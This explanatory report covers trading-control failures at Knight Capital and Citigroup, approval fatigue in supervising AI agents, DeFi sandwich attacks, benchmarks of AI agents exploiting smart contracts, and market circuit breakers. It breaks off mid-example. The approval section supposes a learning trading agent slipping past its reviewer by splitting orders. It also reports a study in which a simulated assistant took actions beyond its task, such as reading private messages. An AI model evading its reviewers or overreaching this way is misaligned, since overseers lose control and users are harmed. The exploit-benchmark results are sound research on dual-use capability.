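The jobs people do in electronic markets depend on each other. Someone watching a faulty system can do little without the authority to stop it, and someone who can't judge a strange price is unlikely to buy at it. A firm can also keep a job in its procedures after people have stopped doing it properly. Two of the best-documented trading failures show how supervision breaks down, although neither involved learning AI.

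### Knight Capital's unread warnings

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes several missed chances to prevent or limit the loss:

1. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had disconnected the counter that told this function when an order was complete.
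2. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
3. After the market opened at 9:30, the router processed 212 small customer orders with the old function. It kept buying and selling long after it had filled them, and made over 4 million trades in 154 shares.
4. Senior staff noticed a large position building up on their risk monitor. The monitor gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.
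5. Staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began making the same error.

Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones.

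The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed the limit within the first second. A simple automatic block could have reacted in that time, which is too short for any person.

People could still have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. The SEC found that a second technician's check or a procedure for acting on the emails could have averted it. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its staff tried to repair the router while it was still running. Knight was losing over $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the router after five minutes would probably have saved most of the money.

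### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading business had far more controls. On 2 May 2022, one of its traders wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares.

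The trader did check the order. But a price feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1, and the field the trader looked at displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, but most were soft warnings that traders could override, and the trader overrode all of these at once. A final confirmation box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

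| What happened to the $444 billion | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected it on arrival | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled it after 14 minutes | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold it | $1.4 billion |

Software therefore stopped about 94% of the sales that a person had mistakenly ordered and approved, and it limited the damage from the rest by spreading them over the day. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

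Citigroup also had people watching for such errors. The usual monitoring desk was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When share prices fell, the covering desk's staff phoned other desks and searched the news for the cause. A second team, whose software filtered out most of its alerts, emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, then waited four hours before following up.

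The trader found the error because a risk report showed a rapidly growing negative exposure of $800 million when it should have shown a positive one of about $1.1 billion. The monitors had many more alerts but no expected exposure to compare them with. This suggests that a supervisor benefits more from an independent idea of what a system should be doing than from a long list of warnings.

The failure followed earlier warning signs. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's banking supervisor, describes a smaller incident on the same desk in 2020, in which a trader closed a pop-up that described a real problem. The trader later explained that traders often received that pop-up. Internal auditors had also found that managers in a related business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft warnings.

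In another Citigroup incident, in May 2021, a program sent about 600 orders a second for a single share. The monitoring teams missed it because the software bug that caused the flood had also disabled the control that would have alerted them. The program had generated more than a million orders by the time the exchange noticed and Citigroup cancelled the parent order. People who rely on a system's own alerts to monitor it may receive none when it fails.

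### The approval dilemma

The first safeguard people suggest for AI agents is often a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Citigroup's trader could have stopped the order with one click but didn't. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) explains why this safeguard may not work. Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, wrote the paper for the US central bankers' annual symposium at Jackson Hole.

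It is hard to decide how often an agent should need a person's approval. If people approve only a few very large trades, the agent may act unchecked when it matters most, but if they have to approve many small ones, they stop reading and click "yes" every time. Brunnermeier adds that a person who can't understand an agent's reasons approves blindly, however rare the requests are. The approval may then establish who is responsible without giving that person any real control.

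The best direct test comes from everyday tasks rather than trading. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant as it handled email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, people approved every action. In the second, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. In the third, people set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: always allow it, never allow it or ask each time.

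| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unneeded actions people approved when asked | Unneeded actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| AI model refers some actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

These results support part of Brunnermeier's argument. People who had to approve every action still let through two out of five of the actions nobody had asked for. But those who faced the most requests were also the strictest, so asking less often did not make people more careful.

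The experiment took about 11 minutes, which is probably too short to measure the fatigue of a working day. Some approvals may have been sensible. For instance, 88% of the people who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Yan also assigned some of the people in the third group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison with that group is less reliable.

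The advance rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and only 16 to "never". The "never" rules blocked all 31 unneeded actions they covered. People felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so a customer's confidence in an approval system is weak evidence of how well it works.

Over longer periods, many people stop approving actions individually. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and computer files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode". Without it, users could face hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 reports, the request did not make clear what the action would do, which is a simple form of Brunnermeier's deeper problem. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong,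 they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm. Automatic approval is also common in ordinary use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic's data on its coding agent. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

Robinhood's customers face the same choice when they decide whether to keep approving their agent's trades. Fifty sensible orders give a customer some reason to trust the next one, so turning approval off isn't necessarily careless. But if the agent placed those orders in a calm market, they are weak evidence of how it will trade in a crash, when a customer who has turned approval off won't be checking its orders.

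*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity have told the US government that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, while Microsoft favours referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. It also cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks that could deliberately wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries. A trading agent that learns from its profits might find ways past its reviewer without any attacker. If the reviewer rejects single orders above $10,000, the agent could discover that ten orders of $9,000 get through.

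Better-organised supervision might help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overseers can come to trust automated output too much, lose interest and eventually lose the skills they need, and that nobody may notice until something fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and having people regularly do the work without AI. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. At Citigroup, the trader who entered the order also dismissed the warnings. A colleague who knew only that the desk wanted to sell $58 million would have been more likely to question a figure of $196 billion. A bank can arrange this kind of review for large orders, but a retail customer has no colleague to do it.

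### Buying when nobody can explain the price

People also steady markets by buying when prices fall too far. Brunnermeier argues that AI traders could discourage them from doing so because of what he calls asymmetric understanding, where one side can predict how the other will respond, but the other systematically misreads the first. This differs from ordinary asymmetric information, where one trader knows a fact that another doesn't, but both think about the market in the same terms, so a trader who learns the missing fact can make sense of the price. Under asymmetric understanding, people could not follow the AI's reasoning even if they had all its data.

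Brunnermeier cites the 2016 match of the board game Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators initially thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it helped win the game, and they later worked out its logic. A trader who sees a price fall by 5% in a minute doesn't have time for that kind of analysis.

Suppose a share that was worth $100 suddenly falls to $95. A trader thinks that either a program has malfunctioned and the share is still worth $100, or someone has learned of bad news that makes it worth $90. If the pattern of trading looks like a malfunction, the trader might put the chance of one at 80%. The share is then worth $98 on average, which is $3 more than its price. If the trader can't tell what happened and considers both explanations equally likely, the share is worth $95 on average, and there is no reason to buy.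 Buying is even less attractive to traders who may have to sell soon, because the price could fall further before it recovers.

Losing such buyers can make a crash much deeper. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the price had to fall by about $5.83 to attract enough buyers for the shares that 400 agents were selling. If half those buyers had stayed away, the price would have had to fall by $11.67. Brunnermeier thinks confused traders might even make a fall worse.

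The 2010 crash fits this argument fairly well, because many firms withdrew when they could not trust the prices. But the market recovered that afternoon, months before the official explanation was published. The fall that Citigroup caused also lasted only a few minutes, though perhaps mainly because Citigroup stopped selling. Buyers evidently don't need a full explanation if they are confident enough about what a share is worth.

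Brunnermeier's own example of aspirin supports this objection. Doctors could use it for about seven decades before scientists explained how it worked, because its effects were stable. Traders could likewise learn from experience that most sudden, unexplained falls reverse. But a trading program, unlike aspirin, can adapt to how people respond to it. If traders always bought after a 5% fall, a program that learned this could push the price down by 5%, buy cheaply and sell to them as the price recovered.

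The buyers don't have to be people, either. Software already supplies most of the liquidity in fast markets, and results from Ibikunle and colleagues suggest it does not always withdraw under stress. The danger is greatest if the software withdraws and no longer enough people have the money, skill and confidence to replace it. Brunnermeier therefore suggests keeping a separate, slower market for human traders, partly to preserve their skills. He describes all this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks.

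### Relying on limits instead

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) argued that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a person in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic". Trading speeds support her second point. Someone who needs ten seconds to check an order can check 2,340 in a trading day, while Knight's router made that many trades in less than two seconds.

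Breeden suggested that the financial system may need more sophisticated ways of governing agents and holding firms accountable, and perhaps market-wide safeguards that could limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. Her concern now extends beyond whether each firm can use its models well to whether anyone can observe and contain what the models do together.

FMSB, the industry body, is more confident in the present system. It argues that every AI model should have a named human owner, and that a market-making agent needs one person responsible for its code and another for its use. It also wants limits on price, order size and losses to be kept outside the AI, so that they work even if nobody understands the model. FMSB expects that complex models can be explained only so far in practice, and would rather check their results.

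This answers part of Brunnermeier's concern. A firm can compare thousands of price forecasts with what happened, even if it can't explain any of them. But it can't judge a model's behavior in a crisis this way, because there may be only one or two crises to learn from.

FMSB also points out that automation has reduced the risks of manual trading. Human traders make typing errors and sometimes hide their losses. Brunnermeier lists three who deceived their employers, at Barings in 1995, Société Générale in 2008 and UBS in 2011. At Citigroup, another hard block would probably have been more reliable than another person. Its New York desk already had a block that cancelled any basket of orders whose total value exceeded a limit, which was $4 billion by the time of the London error. The same block in London would have stopped the entire $444 billion basket. However, it would still have allowed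 a basket up to 69 times the intended $58 million, so the level of the limit matters too.

But people also decide where to set the limits and whether to maintain them. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5%. Citigroup raised that threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the 2022 error. In another of its systems, traders changed a limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, and in August 2020 it reminded the industry that automatic blocks on large trades were important. The two UK regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million. Firm-level limits can work, but this record is a reason to doubt that firms will keep them up to date without outside pressure.

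In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, as one of them did ten months later.

FMSB and Breeden disagree more about the future than about the present. Breeden cites FMSB's review as evidence that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warns that this could change quickly. FMSB accepts that its conclusions would change if an AI system traded without human supervision, or if firms put AI in charge of the limits.

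Even if every firm enforces its limits, their AI agents could together sell too much, because each firm sets limits only for its own orders. Suppose 50 firms each allow an agent to sell up to $20 million of a stock in ten minutes. If one piece of news leads all 50 agents to sell, they can put $1 billion of the stock on the market without breaching any limit, and none of the people responsible for them would know about the other 49.

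## Crypto markets run by smart contracts

Some crypto exchanges have no broker or operator who could limit an agent's orders. Each of these exchanges is a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds traders' money and carries out their trades automatically. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Anyone can send a trade to the contract, and usually anyone can read its code. Traders call this part of the crypto market decentralised finance, or DeFi. It is small, but its completed trades are public, so researchers can measure exploitation there more directly than on a share exchange.

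### Pricing by formula

Most of these exchanges are automated market makers, which set prices by formula instead of matching buyers with sellers. People called liquidity providers deposit two assets in a shared pool. Traders swap one asset for the other and pay the providers a small fee. One widely used formula is the constant-product rule:

x · y = k

Here x is the number of coins in the pool, y is the number of dollars (in practice, often tokens that track the dollar), and k is a constant. Anyone who takes coins out has to put in enough dollars to keep x · y equal to k. The price for a very small trade is y / x.

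Suppose a pool holds 100 coins and $10,000, so k is 1,000,000. Someone buys 10 coins, which leaves 90. The pool must then hold 1,000,000 / 90, or $11,111.11, so the buyer pays $1,111.11 before fees.

| | Coins in pool | Dollars in pool | Price for a very small trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 100 | $10,000.00 | $100.00 |
| After the purchase | 90 | $11,111.11 | $123.46 |

The buyer pays $111.11 a coin on average, and the price rises by 23%. A larger pool, like a deeper order book, reduces the effect of a purchase on the price. With 1,000 coins and $100,000 in the pool, the same purchase would cost $101.01 a coin and raise the price by only 2%.

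Splitting the purchase doesn't make it cheaper, because ten purchases of one coin also cost $1,111.11 in total. If the buyer immediately sells the 10 coins back, the pool pays exactly $1,111.11. A round trip earns nothing by itself, so the pool rules out price manipulation in Huberman and Stanzl's sense. But it can be very profitable if somebody else trades between the purchase and the sale.

### Trading around a visible order

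*Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a study by the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains that pending trades on many blockchains wait in a public area where anyone can read them. A bot that reads them can carry out a "sandwich attack". Suppose a trader sends an order to spend $1,111.11 in the smaller pool above and expects 10 coins.

1. A bot finds the waiting order and pays to have its own purchase go first. It buys five coins for $526.32.
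2. The trader's order goes through at the higher price and brings in only 9.07 coins.
3. The bot sells its five coins for $639.91 and makes about $114 before fees.

Traders can protect themselves by setting a minimum number of coins they will accept. If this trader set it at 9.9 coins, the bot could make only about $12. However, a strict minimum makes an order more likely to fail when the price is moving. ESMA notes that buyers of meme coins, whose prices are extremely volatile, typically accept large price changes, which makes them favourite targets.

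A blockchain processes trades in batches called blocks, whereas a share exchange handles orders as they arrive. Whoever assembles a block can choose the order of the trades in it, so bots bid for the positions they want. ESMA reports that they often pay 90% or more of their revenue for them. According to Radar Digital's *Ethereum*, an attack in November 2026 diverted $3.42 million from a DeFi vault in eight minutes. Another bot copied the attack and withdrew $1.91 million. The builders who assembled the blocks received $1.78 million, more than the original attacker did.

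A sandwich bot can also avoid most of the risk that a spoofer takes by submitting its two trades as a bundle that either goes through completely or has no effect. The same all-or-nothing rule makes "flash loans" possible. A trader can borrow a large sum without collateral because the blockchain undoes the entire transaction unless the trader repays the loan within it. An attacker can therefore move a price a long way without having much money of their own.

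Settled trades on a public blockchain are very hard to reverse. US exchanges cancelled trades after the 2010 crash, but no operator can do that on a public blockchain, because it would mean rewriting the shared record.

### What front-running bots earn

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a typical attack from 10 May 2025. A trader spent 0.83 ether, worth about $1,970, on a token called RATO. A bot had just bought the same token with about twice as much money, so the trader received almost 6% less RATO than expected. The bot then sold its RATO for $128 more than it had spent, before fees.

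Total profits are much less certain. ESMA cites an estimate by the data company EigenPhi that bots on Ethereum made $417 million in profit between December 2022 and January 2025, but notes that EigenPhi has published little about its method. The estimate also includes arbitrage, most of which isn't exploitation in the sense used here. Arbitrage brought in $20.2 million a month in revenue, compared with $16.8 million from sandwich attacks.

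More recent figures for sandwich attacks are far lower. EigenPhi's dashboard showed a profit of $4.75 million for a 30-day period up to March 2026. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an analysis on the forum of the software developer Flashbots, found that three attacks accounted for 99% of that profit and had earned almost nothing. In one of them, the victim had spent $1.44, but the dashboard reported a loss of $1.79 million. It had counted tokens that the bot no longer held and valued them at a price nobody would have paid.

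Without those three attacks, the bots' profit was about $50,000, or less than $1 per attack. The bots also paid $1.4 million in fees. Sandwich attacks on Ethereum were therefore taking roughly $1.4 million a month from traders, nearly all of which went to the network and to those who order the trades. Part of the decline from $16.8 million may be real, because 85% of trades now use private channels that hide them until they settle. But the older totals could contain similar errors, and Flashbots has an interest in showing that trading is safe because it runs one of these private channels.

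Private channels do not stop every attack. *No Place to Hide* (September 2026) found sandwich attacks on protected trades, with a gross profit of around $10 each on Ethereum and Tron and $3.22 on Solana. On Ethereum, attackers placed their trades less precisely around protected orders than they could around public ones. A trade other than the victim's came between the bot's two trades in 96% of unprofitable attacks, but in only 22% of profitable ones.

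*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) studied networks built on Ethereum that keep all pending trades private. The median apparent sandwich attack earned about a tenth of a cent, and lost money once the researchers counted the bot's own price impact. Most of these patterns were probably not deliberate attacks. Hiding orders therefore seems to remove most of the profit, if the private channel's operator is honest. ESMA cites a report on a private channel on Solana, run by a single entity, through which one program made 1.55 million sandwich attacks in 30 days. The program made a profit of $13.4 million, or about $9 per attack.

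These bots trade without a person approving each action, but they don't need to learn anything. They can find the most profitable purchase with a short calculation from the formula and the pending order. AI matters more for finding errors in the contracts' code.

### AI agents tested on flawed contracts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, researchers in programmes run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS, published SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an AI agent gets a private copy of the blockchain as it was before the attack, so no real money is at risk. The agent has 60 minutes to find a flaw in the contract and write a program that profits from it. It succeeds if it increases its balance of the blockchain's own currency by at least 0.1 units.

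Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts. The models' training data could have included descriptions of many of these attacks, so Xiao and colleagues separately examined attacks that happened after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these, or 56%. The rate had been 2% a year earlier.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reported results from May for an updated version with 12 newer attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12. In June, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) presented a larger test based on 541 real incidents. Its exploitation task used 200 of them and gave the agent the flawed function and the type of flaw. The score is the average share of the real attacker's profit that the agent obtained, rather than a success rate.

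| Test | Result | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, all 405 contracts | 207 exploited | $550.1 million |
| SCONE-bench, attacks after the training data ended | 19 exploited (56%) | $4.6 million |
| SCONE-bench update, 12 contracts | All 12 exploited | $35 million |
| CyberChainBench, 200 contracts, best agent (GPT-5.5) | Average score of 43.7% | $57.4 million |

The dollar figures depend heavily on which contracts a test includes. Two contracts supplied 92% of the $4.6 million, and the $35 million comes from a different set. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount taken on the updated test has doubled every 0.7 months across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. With only 12 contracts, this is weak evidence of the exact pace. The comparison between models is more informative because they were all tested on the same contracts. The next best model took about $20 million.

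All these contracts had a known flaw, whereas a real attacker has to search for one. Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of only $218. But search costs are likely to fall, and an attacker could skip unpromising contracts. Four days after an agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

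The same skills can help defenders, who can scan a contract before launching it. Repairing a contract that is already running is harder. In CyberChainBench, a repair counts only if it blocks the original attack and leaves ordinary transactions working. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but its repairs kept the contract usable in only 1.1%. Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94 of the 541 contracts. Many of the others have code that can't be changed, so their developers couldn't install a repair. About a fifth of all the contracts have no public source code.

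OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test of 117 smart contract flaws, which the company built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the original study concluded that agents struggle more to find flaws than to repair or exploit them. EVMbench uses source files and a blank local blockchain, which may make repairs easier. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the flaws EVMbench labels as severe can't be exploited in practice.

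### When learning agents share a pool

Agents can also affect these markets through ordinary trading. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, published in October, used reinforcement learning to train three kinds of trader on hourly prices of the crypto tokens AAVE, ETC and SUI. Each could hold nothing, invest half its money or invest all of it. They differed only in their rewards:

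- The arbitrageur earned a reward for profit, with extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading.
- The manipulator earned a bonus for trading a lot and gave little weight to later profits.
- The herd-follower, a momentum trader, earned a bonus for holding more after prices had risen and less after they had fallen.

Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of heavy losses, while manipulators had the fewest but longest. Arbitrageurs had the most volatile returns but the steadiest risk-adjusted returns. Aldridge and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators target particular kinds of behaviour instead of limiting volatility or turnover for everyone.

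The pilot is far too limited to support this. The agents trained separately and their trades never moved the price, so the manipulator could not manipulate anything. The losses were the agents' own and don't measure the market's stability. Each result covers only about 1,750 hours, or ten weeks. The researchers judged how long the losses lasted by looking at charts. They say the results come from one training run per setup, but another passage mentions five. On two of the three coins, one version of the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing. The volume data were unreliable, since they recorded no trading in about half of all hours even though prices moved.

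A theoretical paper from November, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), models a constant-product pool in which traders affect each other. Some of them follow the herd, buying after every rise and selling after every fall. Buying and then selling back earns nothing if no one else trades in between, so the other traders can profit only by anticipating the herd. Those who trade against it lose on average, because nothing in the model pulls the price back. Learning agents that seek profit therefore either join the herd or stay out.

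Whether the learners end up following the herd depends on how many start out doing so. In one example, when 40% began by following the herd, 98% ended up doing so, compared with fewer than 1% when 15% began that way. If all the profit-seekers join the herd, the average run of falling prices lengthens from 2.6 periods to 3.6. Market makers can shorten these runs, but they all leave at once if too much money is being traded with the trend. In Aldridge's example, they return only after that amount has fallen by more than half.

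A regulator could not detect this from volatility. When traders in the model affect the price about as much as news does, price falls last 6.3 periods on average if traders follow the herd and 1.2 if they trade against it, yet volatility and turnover are the same in both markets. The difference appears only in whether one price rise tends to follow another, and the hourly data from the October study show no significant tendency for this to happen. One likely reason is arbitrage with other exchanges, which the model leaves out. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* estimates that 19 large traders extracted $233.8 million from such arbitrage on Ethereum in 19 months.

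### Which weaknesses regulated exchanges share

Regulated exchanges share with crypto markets the weaknesses that come from other traders' behaviour. A bot can profit from momentum traders or from a fund that buys on a fixed schedule, whether the venue uses an order book or a formula. Market makers can withdraw from either. Paying for a place in a block resembles paying for a faster connection in a latency race, although a faster connection only improves a firm's chance of going first.

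Sandwich attacks carry over less well to share exchanges, because resting orders there are visible but an incoming market order normally isn't until it trades. A broker sees the order earlier, but ESMA points out that trading ahead of a client is generally unlawful in traditional markets. A fast trader can still guess that more orders are coming, but may be wrong.

Open code also lets an agent practise attacking an exact copy of a smart contract, which responds just as the original would unless someone else's transaction changes the original first. The agent can find out whether an attack works, and how much it earns, before risking any money. Simulated share traders, by contrast, may react differently from real ones, and nobody outside a regulated exchange normally has a copy of its software. Xiao and colleagues expect agents to get better at analysing closed software too, but an attacker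 would still have to get stolen money out through banks and brokers that might freeze it.

Having no supervisor mainly affects how much damage an attack does. Staff could disconnect Knight Capital's router and cancel Citigroup's mistaken orders, but many smart contracts have no equivalent control, and some have no reachable owner. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of both flawed contracts, but one didn't reply and they couldn't find a way to contact the other. Some contracts, including 153 of the 541 in CyberChainBench, let an owner replace the code. The owner can then stop an attack, but users have to trust the owner with their money, much as they would an ordinary exchange.

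## Trading limits, halts and market design

Regulated markets have controls that many smart contracts lack. A broker can reject an order, a firm can switch off its own trading program, and an exchange can halt trading in one share or all shares. Controls that cover more of the market generally act later.

| Control | Trigger | Action | Timing | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and size limits | An order is too big or too far from the market price | Software rejects it | Before the order reaches the exchange | Many small orders |
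| Position and loss limits | Holdings or losses reach a cap | Software blocks further orders | Before the next order | Sales of shares the agent already owns |
| Kill switch | Staff or software detect a fault | The firm cancels its waiting orders and stops trading | Seconds, once somebody decides | Positions the firm already holds |
| Single-share pause (US) | Nobody clears the offers at a price limit for 15 seconds | Trading stops for five minutes | At least 15 seconds | Steady falls |
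| Market-wide circuit breaker (US) | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the day at 20% | When the index reaches the trigger | Crashes in single shares |

### Limits on orders, positions and losses

A broker's software might reject any order for more than 10,000 shares, or any bid more than 3% above the last price. These checks catch typing errors and some software faults. But an agent can send 100 orders for 600 shares each without breaking the 10,000-share limit, so regulators also require limits on the total across orders.

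In the US, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or have an unreasonable price or size. An order from a customer's AI agent has to pass through such a broker to reach the exchange. The broker must keep these checks under its own "direct and exclusive" control, so it can't leave them to the customer's agent. Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle charges under this rule, according to Mondaq.

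The EU's counterpart is a technical standard known as RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). The UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms, and it goes into more detail than the US rule:

- Software must check the price, value and volume of each order and cap the number of messages the firm sends.
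- If an algorithm repeats a trade more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Staff must receive alerts about disorderly trading within five seconds.
- The firm must test its algorithms before using them and monitor its own trading for signs of manipulation.

The limit on repeated trades is suited to a fault like Knight's, in which the router kept filling orders that were already complete. However, firms set most of these limits themselves and can set them too loosely to help. Compliance is also uneven. In its 2025 findings, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticised firms that left some types of order out of their price checks or relied on outside vendors' controls without understanding them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which presents its 2026 findings, again reports firms without reasonable limits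 on order size, capital and credit.

Position and loss limits apply to an agent's whole account. They worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulation when combined with an automatic halt, but they don't stop an agent from selling everything it owns. A loss limit can also do harm if the agent is a market maker. If a market maker with a $50,000 loss limit has been buying while everyone else sells, it stops quoting when its losses reach the limit, and the market loses a buyer when buyers are already scarce.

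### Switching off a firm

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately, at every venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that it can stop a faulty program without stopping the rest of its trading. ESMA (2017) clarified that the cancellation requirement doesn't call for a single button covering all of a firm's trading. Exchanges have a similar power to cancel orders under a companion standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, and can suspend a member's access if the member fails to act.

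Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades. If an agent has bought $50 million of shares by mistake, the firm still owns them after pressing the kill switch. The switch can also increase the firm's risk if it interrupts a hedge, which is a second trade that offsets the risk of the first. Suppose a program has sold $10 million of share-index futures and is buying the matching shares. If somebody stops it after it has bought $4 million, a 2% rise in the market costs the firm $120,000 on the $6 million of shares it hasn't bought. A firm therefore needs a plan for its remaining positions, and people who can carry it out without the program.

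### Pausing one share

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced Limit Up-Limit Down, which keeps trades in each stock within a price band. The band normally extends 5% above and below the stock's average trade price over the previous five minutes for large companies, and 10% for most smaller ones.

Suppose a share's average price is $100, so its price band bars trades below $95. Selling pushes the lowest offer down to $95, where 5,000 shares are for sale. If, within 15 seconds, buyers take all of these shares or the sellers cancel their offers, trading continues. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five. Even without a pause, the band prevents one-cent trades like those of 2010.

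A steady fall can avoid triggering a pause because the band follows the average price. If a share falls from $100 by $1 a minute, with trades spread evenly, its average over the last five minutes stays about $2.50 above the current price. The exchanges update the average only when it has moved by at least 1%, which can widen the gap by up to about another dollar. The price stays inside the 5% band, so it can fall to $85 in 15 minutes without a pause. This is also why the simulated pause failed to stop Wang and Saxena's headline crashes.

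The rule also has a gap when buyers disappear. If the best bid drops below the band while the best offer stays inside it, sellers have nobody to trade with, but trading doesn't pause automatically. The main exchange can declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. The bands apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m.

A five-minute trading pause may be too short to check a false report. In April 2025, the White House denied a tariff rumour 22 minutes after the first known post. But a pause gives people time to notice a program's mistake, and it stops agents from selling in the meantime.

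Trading pauses are common when markets are volatile. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that over 28% of shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq had at least one pause in March 2020, up from 1.4% in January.

### Stopping the whole market

US market-wide circuit breakers halt trading when the S&P 500 falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends the day's trading. According to NYSE, the 7% breaker triggered for the first time on 9 March 2020, and again on 12, 16 and 18 March. Trading restarts with an auction, which collects orders and sets a single opening price.

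A halt works only if every linked market stops. If shares stop trading but options on them don't, a program can keep selling through the options. The SEC noted that options exchanges were slow to respond to halt messages in March 2020. The exchanges have since fixed this delay and must now take part in regular tests and analyse every halt. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* calls for share and futures markets to coordinate in the hours before the opening as well.

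### Do halts calm markets?

Halts could make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the trigger seems to attract the price. In an invented example, a fund must sell 10,000 shares today. The price is $96, and trading will stop if it reaches $95. Selling immediately would bring an average of $95.50 a share. The fund estimates that waiting would give it a 60% chance of selling at $97 and a 40% chance of a further fall.

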